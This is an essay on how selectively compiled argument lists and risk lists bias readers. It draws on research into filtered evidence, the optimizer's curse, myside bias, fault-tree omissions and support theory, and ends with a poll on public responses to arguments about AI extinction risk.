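Take the model with twelve arguments on one side and eight on the other. Suppose an advocate has a 75% chance of finding each argument for his claim, presents all those he finds in no particular order, and mentions none against. You start at 50%. Once he has made six arguments and might have more, you should be at about 59%. If he then stops, you should drop to 11%, because an advocate with a true claim would usually have found more. If he had stopped after eight, you should be at 66%. Yudkowsky described this pattern in a comment under his essay, saying that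 belief rises while the arguer talks and falls sharply when he says "therefore", because then he has no more arguments to come. Another commenter added that listeners learn something even earlier, because people usually begin with their best arguments.

The same reasoning helps with a harder case, an organisation that works on a danger created by people. Its work may reduce the danger or make it worse, so the total value could be positive or negative. The organisation's own list of benefits is still, in principle, evidence about the sign of the total, and might even be evidence that it is negative, as the example of the advocate who stopped at six shows. The list is no evidence at all only if the organisation could produce an equally good one whatever the truth, which makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1. It is also almost no use to a reader who knows nothing about how the organisation made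 it, because that reader can't tell which way to adjust.

The fact that somebody selected an argument doesn't justify ignoring it, as Yudkowsky warned in both essays. He pointed out that people annoyed by a contrary argument usually know the subject already, including the best arguments on their own side. They have no reason to suppose that the arguer is hiding further points that support their side, so they should take the argument at face value. Selection matters most to newcomers who have heard only one side.

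### When interested parties reveal everything

Economists have studied a setting in which selection does no harm. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews this work and includes the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of running costs. Suppose furnaces have an efficiency rating from 1 to 5, and each seller knows her furnace's rating and can prove it with a certificate but can't forge one. A seller with a 5 will show the certificate. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 gains by showing hers. Silence now means at most a 3, and the reasoning continues until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking. Buyers who infer the worst from silence therefore learn every rating, even though every seller is trying to look good.

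Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker needs competing advocates. One advocate may be enough if she reasons strategically, knows which facts are relevant and knows what each party wants. If she lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition does not generally make up for this. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then has a reason to report facts that hurt the other. It can also help if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

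Courts rely on opposed parties in this way. Yudkowsky thought that two clever arguers would be almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but that many real questions have more than two sides. For example, the residents and the council may argue about closing a street without anyone representing the bus driver.

Open-ended debates about risk also fail most of the other conditions. Unlike a furnace buyer, who knows that every furnace has a rating, a reader doesn't know how many arguments exist. If a list has no argument about some danger, the author may have hidden one, never thought of one, or looked for one and found nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the chain of inferences from silence breaks down once the audience is unsure what the speaker knows. Two opposed advocates also can't report an argument that neither has thought of.

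Including some opposing arguments doesn't prove honesty either. *Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011) models an expert who may be biased, and who can show that each argument is genuine but not that he has disclosed them all. In every equilibrium, the biased expert includes some arguments against the option he prefers. The decision-maker understands why and is not influenced by them. A short "objections" section in an advocate's report deserves similar caution.

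Competition works less well when statements are hard to check or burdensome to make. Vaccari (2023) notes that relying on two opposed parties is safe when both are well informed and would lose more than they gain by misreporting. People lose very little by exaggerating an argument about a future danger. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing information is burdensome, an extra advocate can leave the audience worse off, because each may disclose less when others are also disclosing.

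Real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of arguments about rare catastrophes get almost no feedback.

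### Keeping only what looks strongest

Bias can arise even when an editor treats both sides fairly. If he has room for six of fifteen arguments, he will keep those that look strongest to him. Some look strong because he has overestimated them, so the six he keeps will on average be weaker than he thinks. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, reproduced in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Someone estimates each one with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and with ten options it would average 1.54. So if people have proposed ten worthless arguments for a plan and three against it, and each side presents its best, the plan will usually seem to have the better case. The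 effect gets smaller as the true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their paper.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, applies the curse to rankings of threats to humanity. Its model draws the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law with a minimum of one in ten million, so small probabilities are common and large ones rare. A simulated researcher estimates each probability, with errors within a factor of 100 about 68% of the time, and picks the threat with the highest estimate. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold. In one run, a threat with an estimated 6.64% chance of destroying humanity had a true probability of 0.00002%.

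Selection in the model also favours threats about which little is known. In another version, half the threats were "grounded", with errors typically within a factor of 10, and half were "speculative", with errors typically within a factor of 100. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one.

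Several readers objected to the model's assumptions. dan.pandori argued that the parameters fully explain the result, because the true risks vary about a hundredfold while the errors span eight orders of magnitude. The blogger reran the model with a wider range of true risks and smaller errors. The median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold, which is a serious bias but hundreds of times smaller than the headline figure. Jack_S objected that the model practically excludes high-probability threats from the start and doesn't let researchers learn from evidence. The blogger acknowledges that nobody can check the model against true extinction probabilities, and that it leaves out correlations between threats, which would probably weaken the effect.

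The usual correction shows why the parameters matter so much. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did another team whose similar article appeared a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of that article's authors. In its simplest form, the method pulls each estimate towards the typical value for its class:

corrected estimate = typical value + [V ÷ (V + E)] × (estimate − typical value)

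Here V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose a typical threat has a probability of one in a million and a researcher estimates one at 1 in 100. Working with logarithms to base 10, and assuming bell-shaped distributions, the correction gives:

| Typical spread of true risks | Typical error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 | 1 in 160,000 |
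| Factor of 100 | Factor of 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Factor of 100 | Factor of 10 | 1 in 630 |

The result also depends on the typical value. If it were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the first row would become about 1 in 4,000. Jim Buhler raised this problem in the comments on titotal's post. Evaluators of health programmes have a good reference class because they know roughly how effective such programmes tend to be, but it isn't clear what the reference class for extinction risks should be.

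In reply to the complaint that this correction uses no new information about a threat, titotal argued that coming top of a very uncertain ranking is itself evidence that the threat is overrated. This is an application of the rule for filtered evidence, and it applies to anyone who would otherwise take the top estimate at face value. A reader who has already corrected every estimate using a sound typical value doesn't need to correct again for the ranking.

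Correcting the estimates doesn't always change the choice of threat. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and share the same typical value, the correction shrinks them all without changing their order, so the threat with the highest estimate is still the best guess for the worst one. The commenter MaxReith pointed out that the order can change when some estimates are much more uncertain than others, so a grounded threat may deserve priority over a speculative one with a higher estimate. Jack_S replied that high uncertainty can also be a reason to study the speculative threat, since the findings could redirect many other people's work.

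## Searching for arguments on one's own side

The example with twelve arguments on one side and eight on the other assumed that searchers find 75% of the arguments for a claim and 25% of those against it. Psychologists have measured how one-sided real searches are, mostly by asking students to write down their thoughts on a public issue and counting the reasons for each side.

*Myside bias* is the tendency to produce and favour reasons for the view one already holds. A resident who thinks of five reasons to close her street and only one against may be showing this bias in the reasons she produces. If she reads other people's reasons and finds fault only with the ones she dislikes, she is showing it in how she judges them. Only the first form of the bias leaves reasons off the list altogether.

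A person can also reach a slanted verdict by *motivated stopping*, which means ending a search once it gives a welcome answer. Suppose each reason that occurs to the resident has a 60% chance of favouring the closure if it is a good idea, and a 40% chance if it isn't. She stops as soon as she has one more reason for it than against it, and gives up after ten. She will find such a lead 88% of the time if the closure is a good idea and 59% of the time if it isn't. Her verdict that the reasons favour closure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as a single reason. If she had always continued to ten, reasons for closure would have outnumbered reasons against it 63% of the time if it is a good idea and 17% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 3.8. A neighbour who sees her whole list can still weigh it correctly, because a lead of one reason is equally strong evidence whichever rule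 she used to stop. If the neighbour hears only the verdict, he will probably overrate it.

### How many reasons people give for each side

In *Learning to reason*, Perkins (2019) describes twelve experiments that he and his colleagues at Harvard completed in the 1980s. For these experiments, Perkins chose issues that anyone could argue from either side using common knowledge, including public school funding and a freeze on nuclear weapons.

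In one experiment, 20 high-school students each had fifteen minutes to list their thoughts, with instructions to show good thinking and not to persuade anyone. An interviewer then pressed them for more, using only general prompts, such as asking for a set number of further arguments or for the other side's case.

| Average number of arguments | Own side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Before prompting | 3.5 | 0.7 |
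| Added after prompting | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Share of the total given before prompting | 48% | 13% |

Without prompting, the students wrote down about half the arguments they could produce for their own side and about an eighth of those they could produce for the other side. This is more lopsided than the three-to-one search in the earlier example, although the gap may be exaggerated because some of the prompts asked specifically for the other side. All but one of the students said they had enough time. Perkins notes that people usually run out of ideas within about five minutes if nobody prompts them, but he didn't test why. Motivated stopping can't be the whole explanation, because the students stopped early on both sides.

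With more balanced lists, only three of the 20 students reversed their position. Of the other 17, twelve were exactly as confident as before, four were more confident and one was less.

Asking students for both sides achieved less than the interviewer did. Another 20 students wrote about one issue, then were asked to give as many reasons as possible on both sides of a second issue. On average, their arguments for the other side rose from 0.8 to 2.0, while those for their own side fell from 3.1 to 2.5, though that drop could be due to chance.

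Training in argument didn't reliably help either. Students in a two-semester debate class, whose teachers stressed both sides, gained an average of one argument for their own side and none for the other. Perkins and his colleagues raised the average number of arguments for the other side from 1.2 to 2.3 with a sixteen-lesson course in which students practised finding reasons against their own position.

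People may search for arguments on both sides more evenly when the decision is their own. Perkins recruited 39 adults in the middle of a major decision about work, health or family, and they gave an average of 4.7 reasons for the option they favoured and 4.0 against it. On the nuclear freeze, the same people gave 2.5 reasons for their own position and 1.4 against it. But Perkins had advertised for people facing a difficult choice, so the sample would have missed anyone who had easily made a one-sided decision.

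### Why the lists are one-sided

An uneven list doesn't prove that its author is biased. Someone may hold a view because she knows more reasons for it, and would then list more reasons on that side even after a fair search. The prompting experiment is evidence that this doesn't fully explain uneven lists, because the students could have given plenty of contrary arguments.

People can be one-sided even when arguing for something they dislike, and a preference for their own position can't explain those cases. In *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, Wolfe and Britt (2008) asked 86 students to write about a proposal for two years of compulsory university mathematics, which nearly all of them opposed. The students could read eight web pages supporting the proposal and eight opposing it, took notes, and wrote an essay for the side they were assigned. An essay may reasonably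 contain more arguments for its own thesis, so Wolfe and Britt counted an essay as biased only if it left out the other side completely. By that standard, 40% were biased, and students arguing for the unpopular proposal were no less likely to write a biased essay than those arguing against it.

The students read about seven of the eight opposing pages on average, but many left the material out of their notes. Among those who knew their side in advance and could read as they pleased, 42% noted nothing from the other side, compared with 4% of everyone else. Telling students to read for a balanced understanding reduced the share of one-sided essays from 50% to 28%. Nearly all of that improvement came from students arguing for the view they already held, whose rate fell from 56% to 11%. The rate for students defending the proposal they disliked stayed at 43%.

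Beliefs about the issue may still affect what people write. In *Beliefs influence argumentative essay writing*, Hart, Wolfe and colleagues (2024) reached that conclusion from a study of 324 people who either believed or disbelieved that gun control works.

Some people also leave out the other side because they think one-sided arguments are better. In *Myside bias in thinking about abortion* (Baron, 1995), students made notes on the morality of early abortion as if preparing for a class discussion, then graded notes attributed to other students. Most gave one-sided notes better grades, even when they disagreed with that side. Those who preferred one-sided notes also tended to write them. Wolfe and Britt found something similar when they asked their students what makes a good argument. About half of those who had left out the other side mentioned facts, compared with about a quarter of those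 who had included it. One student wrote that enough facts will win anyone over. People who think this way may not see a one-sided list as incomplete, so telling them to try harder would probably produce a longer list with the same slant.

Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the bias. In a sample of 99 college and graduate students, Perkins found that those who scored higher on a short vocabulary-based intelligence test tended to give more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.37) but not for the other side (−0.08), so their lists were longer and more lopsided. This pattern didn't appear among high-school students in the same analysis. Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, asked 112 undergraduates for arguments on both sides of three issues. The students gave more for their own side on all three, and the size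 of the gap was unrelated to their cognitive ability. Later studies have mostly had similar results, at least when participants weren't told to set their opinions aside.

Toplak and Stanovich found less bias among students in later years of university, even after allowing for age and ability. Education could explain this, but they compared different students instead of following the same ones over time, so less biased students could also be more likely to stay enrolled. Perkins had earlier found almost no benefit from ordinary schooling.

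### Looking for reasons against one's own answer

If people neglect contrary reasons, asking them for some should make their judgements more accurate. This is hard to check on public issues, which have no answer key. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right.

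The analysis of the first experiment included 68 people. When they answered questions without listing reasons, they were 72% confident on average and right 63% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points. They then answered more questions, this time first writing down every reason they could find for and against each option. Their confidence fell to 70% and their accuracy rose to 67%, which reduced their overconfidence to 3 points.

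A second experiment with 200 people tested which kind of reason had helped. Each person answered some questions normally, then answered others where they were asked to write down one or two reasons after choosing. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the share of correct answers, so lower is better.

| Reasons requested | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
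|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One against it | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contrary reasons help, because the improvement in calibration was statistically significant only for people who wrote just a reason against their answer. But calibration error fell by the same 0.006 for people who wrote one reason for and one against, so this is weak evidence of a difference. The reasons themselves are better evidence, because when people gave one of each kind, the contrary one often just qualified the other. Another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each option before choosing, didn't improve at all.

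Finding contrary reasons was also difficult. Of the 66 people asked for a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for it. Even people who listed contrary reasons seemed to ignore them when deciding how sure they were. In the first experiment, confidence in an answer correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for it and almost not at all with the strength of the reasons against it.

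Telling people to consider the opposite possibility seems to reduce bias more than a general appeal to be fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports one experiment on how people assess new evidence about social issues and another on how they test impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were instructed to consider the opposite possibility or were given materials that made it more prominent. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both experiments. However, the experiments tested how people judge and seek evidence, not how they compile a list of arguments.

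One well-known result suggests that asking for too many contrary reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think after an event that the outcome was more predictable than it was. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and most of them learned who had won. Some then had to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, the average probabilities for the actual outcome were:

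| Group | Probability |
|---|---|
| Not told the outcome | 48% |
| Told the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Told the outcome, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Told the outcome, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

Sanna and colleagues explained that people who struggle to find ten alternatives infer that there can't be many. That inference could be sensible for someone who knows the subject and has searched hard, but a student who struggles after reading one paragraph about the war learns mainly that her own knowledge is limited.

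There are several reasons not to rely on this result. Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, reported odd statistical patterns in his work, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). Journals later retracted at least eight of his papers, and Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) describes the extent of the fraud as still unclear. The proposed mechanism is also in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can fully explain 200 significant findings on how the difficulty of recalling examples affects judgement, and that the only registered replication supports this view. For the 1975 study from which Sanna's team adapted the war story, FORRT's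 *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2021, and two failures, one of them from 2025.

Telling people to stop at two objections would be premature. Koriat and colleagues measured the largest improvement when they asked people for every reason they could find, although people gave only about three per question. Perkins's quotas also produced many more contrary arguments without making most students more confident.

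### Leaving the search to opponents

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that reasoning evolved to search for arguments on one's own side. According to their argumentative theory, its main function is to argue with other people, so each person can concentrate on their own case and leave the objections to someone with a reason to look for them. Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that Mercier and Sperber haven't adequately defended their assumption that persuading others of one's own beliefs is an evolutionary advantage. But this division of labour could work well today whatever its origin.

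We can use a small model to test when searching for arguments on one's own side works. Two people search independently for arguments about the false claim from the earlier example, which has eight arguments for it and twelve against, and then pool what they find. Biased searchers again find 75% of the arguments on their own side and 25% of the others, while an even-handed searcher finds half of the arguments on each side.

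| Who searches | Arguments for, on average | Arguments against, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two opponents | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Two even-handed people | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Two supporters of the claim | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| A supporter and a half-hearted opponent, who finds a third as much as a keen one | 6.2 | 5.3 |

The two opponents do better than the two even-handed people because they duplicate less of each other's work. But the benefit disappears if one side is absent, as in a community whose members share a view, or makes little effort. With a half-hearted opponent, the pool of arguments still favors the wrong conclusion, much as it would with a second supporter. The model also assumes that each side's blind spots are unrelated to the other's, and that neither side withholds what it finds.

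It can be hard to motivate someone to search for opposing arguments by assigning them the task. Wolfe and Britt's students wrote an average of 549 words against the mathematics requirement but only 288 when they had to defend it, and their arguments for it were fewer and less developed. An assigned critic, a remedy discussed below, may also search less hard than a real opponent.

Even keen opponents must listen to each other. *Natural born arguers*, a summary of the theory for teachers, describes argument as essentially cooperative because people must be ready to change their minds. Taking a side seems to make that harder. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions were substantially biased towards that side. Opponents may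 therefore compile a good list of arguments together but judge it poorly, which is one reason to have somebody else judge it.

### Experts

Most of this research used students, and none of it tested established experts listing risks in their own field. The closest groups studied were people in professional training and people who argue for a living.

Perkins tested students before and after several courses. At the start, first-year law students at a prestigious school wrote an average of 4.1 arguments for their own side, more than students in any of the other courses, but only 0.9 for the other side. A year of legal training did not significantly change either number, even though lawyers need to anticipate their opponents' arguments.

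Published writers mention the other side more often than students do. In earlier work, Wolfe and Britt examined 35 opinion pieces and found that nearly all of the 13 longer essays mentioned the other side, as did all the USA Today editorials and 70% of the shorter replies printed beside them. Between half and two thirds of their student writers had mentioned nothing from the other side. The difference may be due to professional skill, editors, or the expectation that readers will write in to complain. The professionals usually brought up an opposing argument to rebut it, so they had good reason to choose one they could answer.

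## How what is listed hides what is left out

The reader of a list could compensate for a hasty or one-sided search by allowing for what the compilers missed. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, and the best-known experiment used a diagram of reasons a car won't start.

A fault tree is a diagram in which engineers trace a failure back, one layer of causes at a time, until they reach events simple enough to give a probability. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) includes a tree for radioactive waste buried in a salt deposit. A large meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcano could release the waste directly. Groundwater could also carry it out after reaching it through a geological fault, an accidental borehole or a badly sealed mine shaft. Engineers can estimate the chance of a release by combining the probabilities from the bottom of the tree up. Leaving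 a cause out of the tree has the same effect on the estimate as giving it a probability of zero.

### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked college students to think of 100 delays caused by a car failing to start, and to estimate how many had each cause. Some students saw a full tree of causes with six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Each named branch listed detailed causes, and a seventh branch read "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

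People who noticed the gap should have moved the share of the missing branches into "all other problems". The researchers worked out how large that entry should have been by adding up what the full-tree group gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report these averages, including those for a group of garage mechanics:

| Who saw which tree | People | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
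|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students should have added 39 percentage points to "all other problems" but added only 6, and gave the rest to the branches they could see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%. The ratio between those two was about 1.4 in both groups, but other ratios between listed causes changed. Students with the full tree blamed the starting system about 1.35 times as often as the ignition system, while those whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches blamed the two almost equally. Mechanics with the full tree blamed the battery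 more than four times as often as the fuel system, while those with the cut tree blamed it only about twice as often. The groups were small, so chance may explain some of this. Still, when the numbers are people's estimates, comparing only the listed items with each other, as Salmon did with theories, may not reliably avoid the effects of an omission. The clearer effect was that people overestimated how much the listed causes explained altogether.

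The figures in the last column come from other people's opinions, because the researchers didn't compare anyone's answers with repair records. The experiment is good evidence that estimates depend on which branches people see, but it can't show which tree produced more accurate estimates. The full tree may have led students to overrate vandalism, for example.

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same cut tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which understates this difference. The size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain because there were only 29 of them in total, and they still failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

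In a second study, people who saw trees with branches removed also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. So leaving dangers out of a list can make the listed ones look like a larger share of the problem and make the whole problem look smaller.

Engineers have missed branches in real systems too. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables of separate safety systems ran close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees make floods rarer but can raise the average yearly damage by encouraging people to build on flood plains. Checking each component separately would not have been enough in any of these cases, because the trouble came from how components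 affected each other or how people responded to them.

### Availability, ambiguity and credibility

The original explanation for the neglect was *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it fails when examples are memorable for some other reason. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged that homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many. Two newspapers from opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause correlated with people's estimates at about 0.70.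 That doesn't prove the papers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already find important.

A printed list has the same kind of influence. It gives every entry *salience*, meaning that the entry catches the eye or comes readily to mind, whatever its importance. "All other problems" is also on the page, but reading it doesn't bring a stolen battery or an empty tank to mind.

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found similar neglect among managers in a 1988 study. They attributed it largely to availability, and their remedy was to extend the tree so that people see more causes when they assign their numbers.

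Two other explanations would make the people in these experiments look more reasonable. First, it can be unclear where a cause belongs. Someone whose tree has no battery branch might put a corroded battery cable under the starting system, and would then be right to leave it out of "all other problems". Second, people may assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and wouldn't have left out anything major. If so, their low estimates for "all other problems" were sensible, because lists usually do include the major causes, and the experimenters misled them by breaking that convention.

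Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, separately observed which causes people could think of, and checked how people sorted causes into branches. They found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity made matters worse wherever a tree's designer could not remove it. People did have clear expectations about what makes a fault tree credible, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the neglect to them, so the charitable reading has little support, at least for fault trees. However, readers of a published risk assessment may trust its authors more than participants trust a cover story.

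If people neglect missing causes because they don't think of them, knowing more about the subject should help. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased and more accurate, but still didn't fully allow for the missing branches.

Ofir also found a possible problem with asking people to extend a tree themselves. Those who had to come up with more causes of failure gave less to "all other problems" than those who had to come up with fewer. They found the task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were uncommon. His later experiments suggested that this happens to people who know little about a subject, while people who know more rely on the causes they recall. This resembles Sanna's explanation of why listing ten alternatives backfired, and the doubts about research on ease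 of recall apply here too. Still, it would make sense to have somebody knowledgeable extend the tree, or to supply missing causes instead of demanding them. A pre-mortem, discussed below, changes the prompt by having people assume that the failure has already happened.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such results. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge the probability of a description, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B must be true, and s stands for support, then

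judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

The formula looks like ordinary probability. What makes it different is how support changes when someone *unpacks* a description, which means spelling out the cases it covers. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide as an example:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(by an acquaintance) + s(by a stranger)

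All three expressions cover the same deaths. Support can increase from left to right because the longer wording may remind people of cases they had overlooked and makes the cases they already knew about more salient.

Suppose a smoke alarm stayed silent during a fire, and the householder wonders whether the battery was to blame. "The battery" has a support of 3 and "something else" has 2. If someone unpacks "something else" into dust in the sensor, faulty wiring, removal by a lodger and anything further, those have supports of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 4. Unpacking "the battery" into a flat, missing or badly fitted one gives 2, 1.5 and 1, or 4.5 in total. Assuming that the supports simply add up, the householder's answers would be:

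| What someone spells out | Support for the battery | Support for the rest | Judged probability that it was the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Only the other causes | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Only the battery faults | 4.5 | 2 | 69% |
| Both sides | 4.5 | 4 | 53% |

No row gives the householder any new information about this alarm. Yet the person who words the question can change the answer by 26 percentage points without saying anything false.

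Doctors show the effect too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last of these 50% on average. The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered exactly the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

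The wording can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Both versions of the description said that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a CAT scan of the head. When it named four more serious conditions as well, 32% did.

Asking about possibilities one at a time creates a related problem. Another 52 physicians, in Tel Aviv, read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living between one and ten years, or living longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%, though exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. With only two outcomes, the averages added up to about 100%. Students who judged the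 chance of surviving the hospital stay said 78% on average, and those who judged the chance of dying said 21%. So people overrate the outcome they are asked about when the alternative combines several unnamed possibilities, not simply because they are asked about it.

New evidence can further inflate the probabilities people give to rival possibilities. In an experiment by Koehler and colleagues, 115 people were told one course a university student had taken and gave a separate probability that the student was majoring in each of four social sciences. Only seven people's totals averaged 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course suited all four subjects, such as statistics, than when it suited none of them, such as modern physics. A fact that fits every possibility about equally should leave their probabilities roughly where they were, but here it raised them all. Someone who asks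 experts about each rival cause of a disaster separately and adds up the answers may therefore get too high a total, especially if the background evidence is alarming in a general way.

### Dividing arguments more finely

Support theory suggests that one side of a debate can gain by dividing its arguments more finely. An opponent of closing a street could list "worse access" as one objection, or split it into slower ambulances, a longer bus route, missed deliveries and visitors with nowhere to park. All four are true and none duplicates another, so a careful reader would have no reason to remove any. But together they will probably seem weightier than the single entry, while the benefits are still listed only as a quieter street. Robock's advice not to count entries solves only part of the problem, because readers who never count may still be swayed by the longer list.

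In the car experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding or removing detail within branches had only small effects, but people gave a branch more importance when it was split into two separate branches. The street's defenders should therefore gain more from four headings than from one heading with four examples under it.

Economists find the same pattern in choices between gambles. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, showed people tables of what each gamble would pay in different events. Dividing one event into two made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the gamble that did better in that event, even though the split changed neither the odds nor the payments. Each further split had a smaller effect, so an advocate gains most from the first few.

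Splitting a category into weak examples sometimes makes people judge it less likely, which conflicts with the simple version of support theory. An advocate who pads a list with trivial points could therefore weaken their own case. These experiments also concern events and payments, not reasons for or against a policy, so applying them to arguments is a reasonable guess rather than an established result.

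Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For a two-column list, that means unpacking the benefits as finely as the risks, or grouping both under broad headings, and checking whether the conclusion changes. But arguments have no natural unit, so two honest editors could still disagree about what counts as the same level of detail.

### Arguments about AI put to the public

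A small poll on AI risk comes closer to testing how people respond to arguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports a survey of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the probability again. Their first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

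In some rounds, counterarguments appeared under each argument for the risk. Of the 40 people who saw those versions, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change. This puzzled the researchers at first, because people often lowered their estimates after calling an argument fairly compelling. In the main round, after the researchers had removed the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%. Whether people saw counterarguments may have affected their estimates more than which argument they read.

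One of the eleven arguments, a control, claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. Either many participants responded to the presence of an argument more than its content, or the answers were too noisy to separate good arguments from irrelevant ones. An appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A reader suggested that it may have lowered people's estimates by mentioning a figure of 5%, lower than many had started with.

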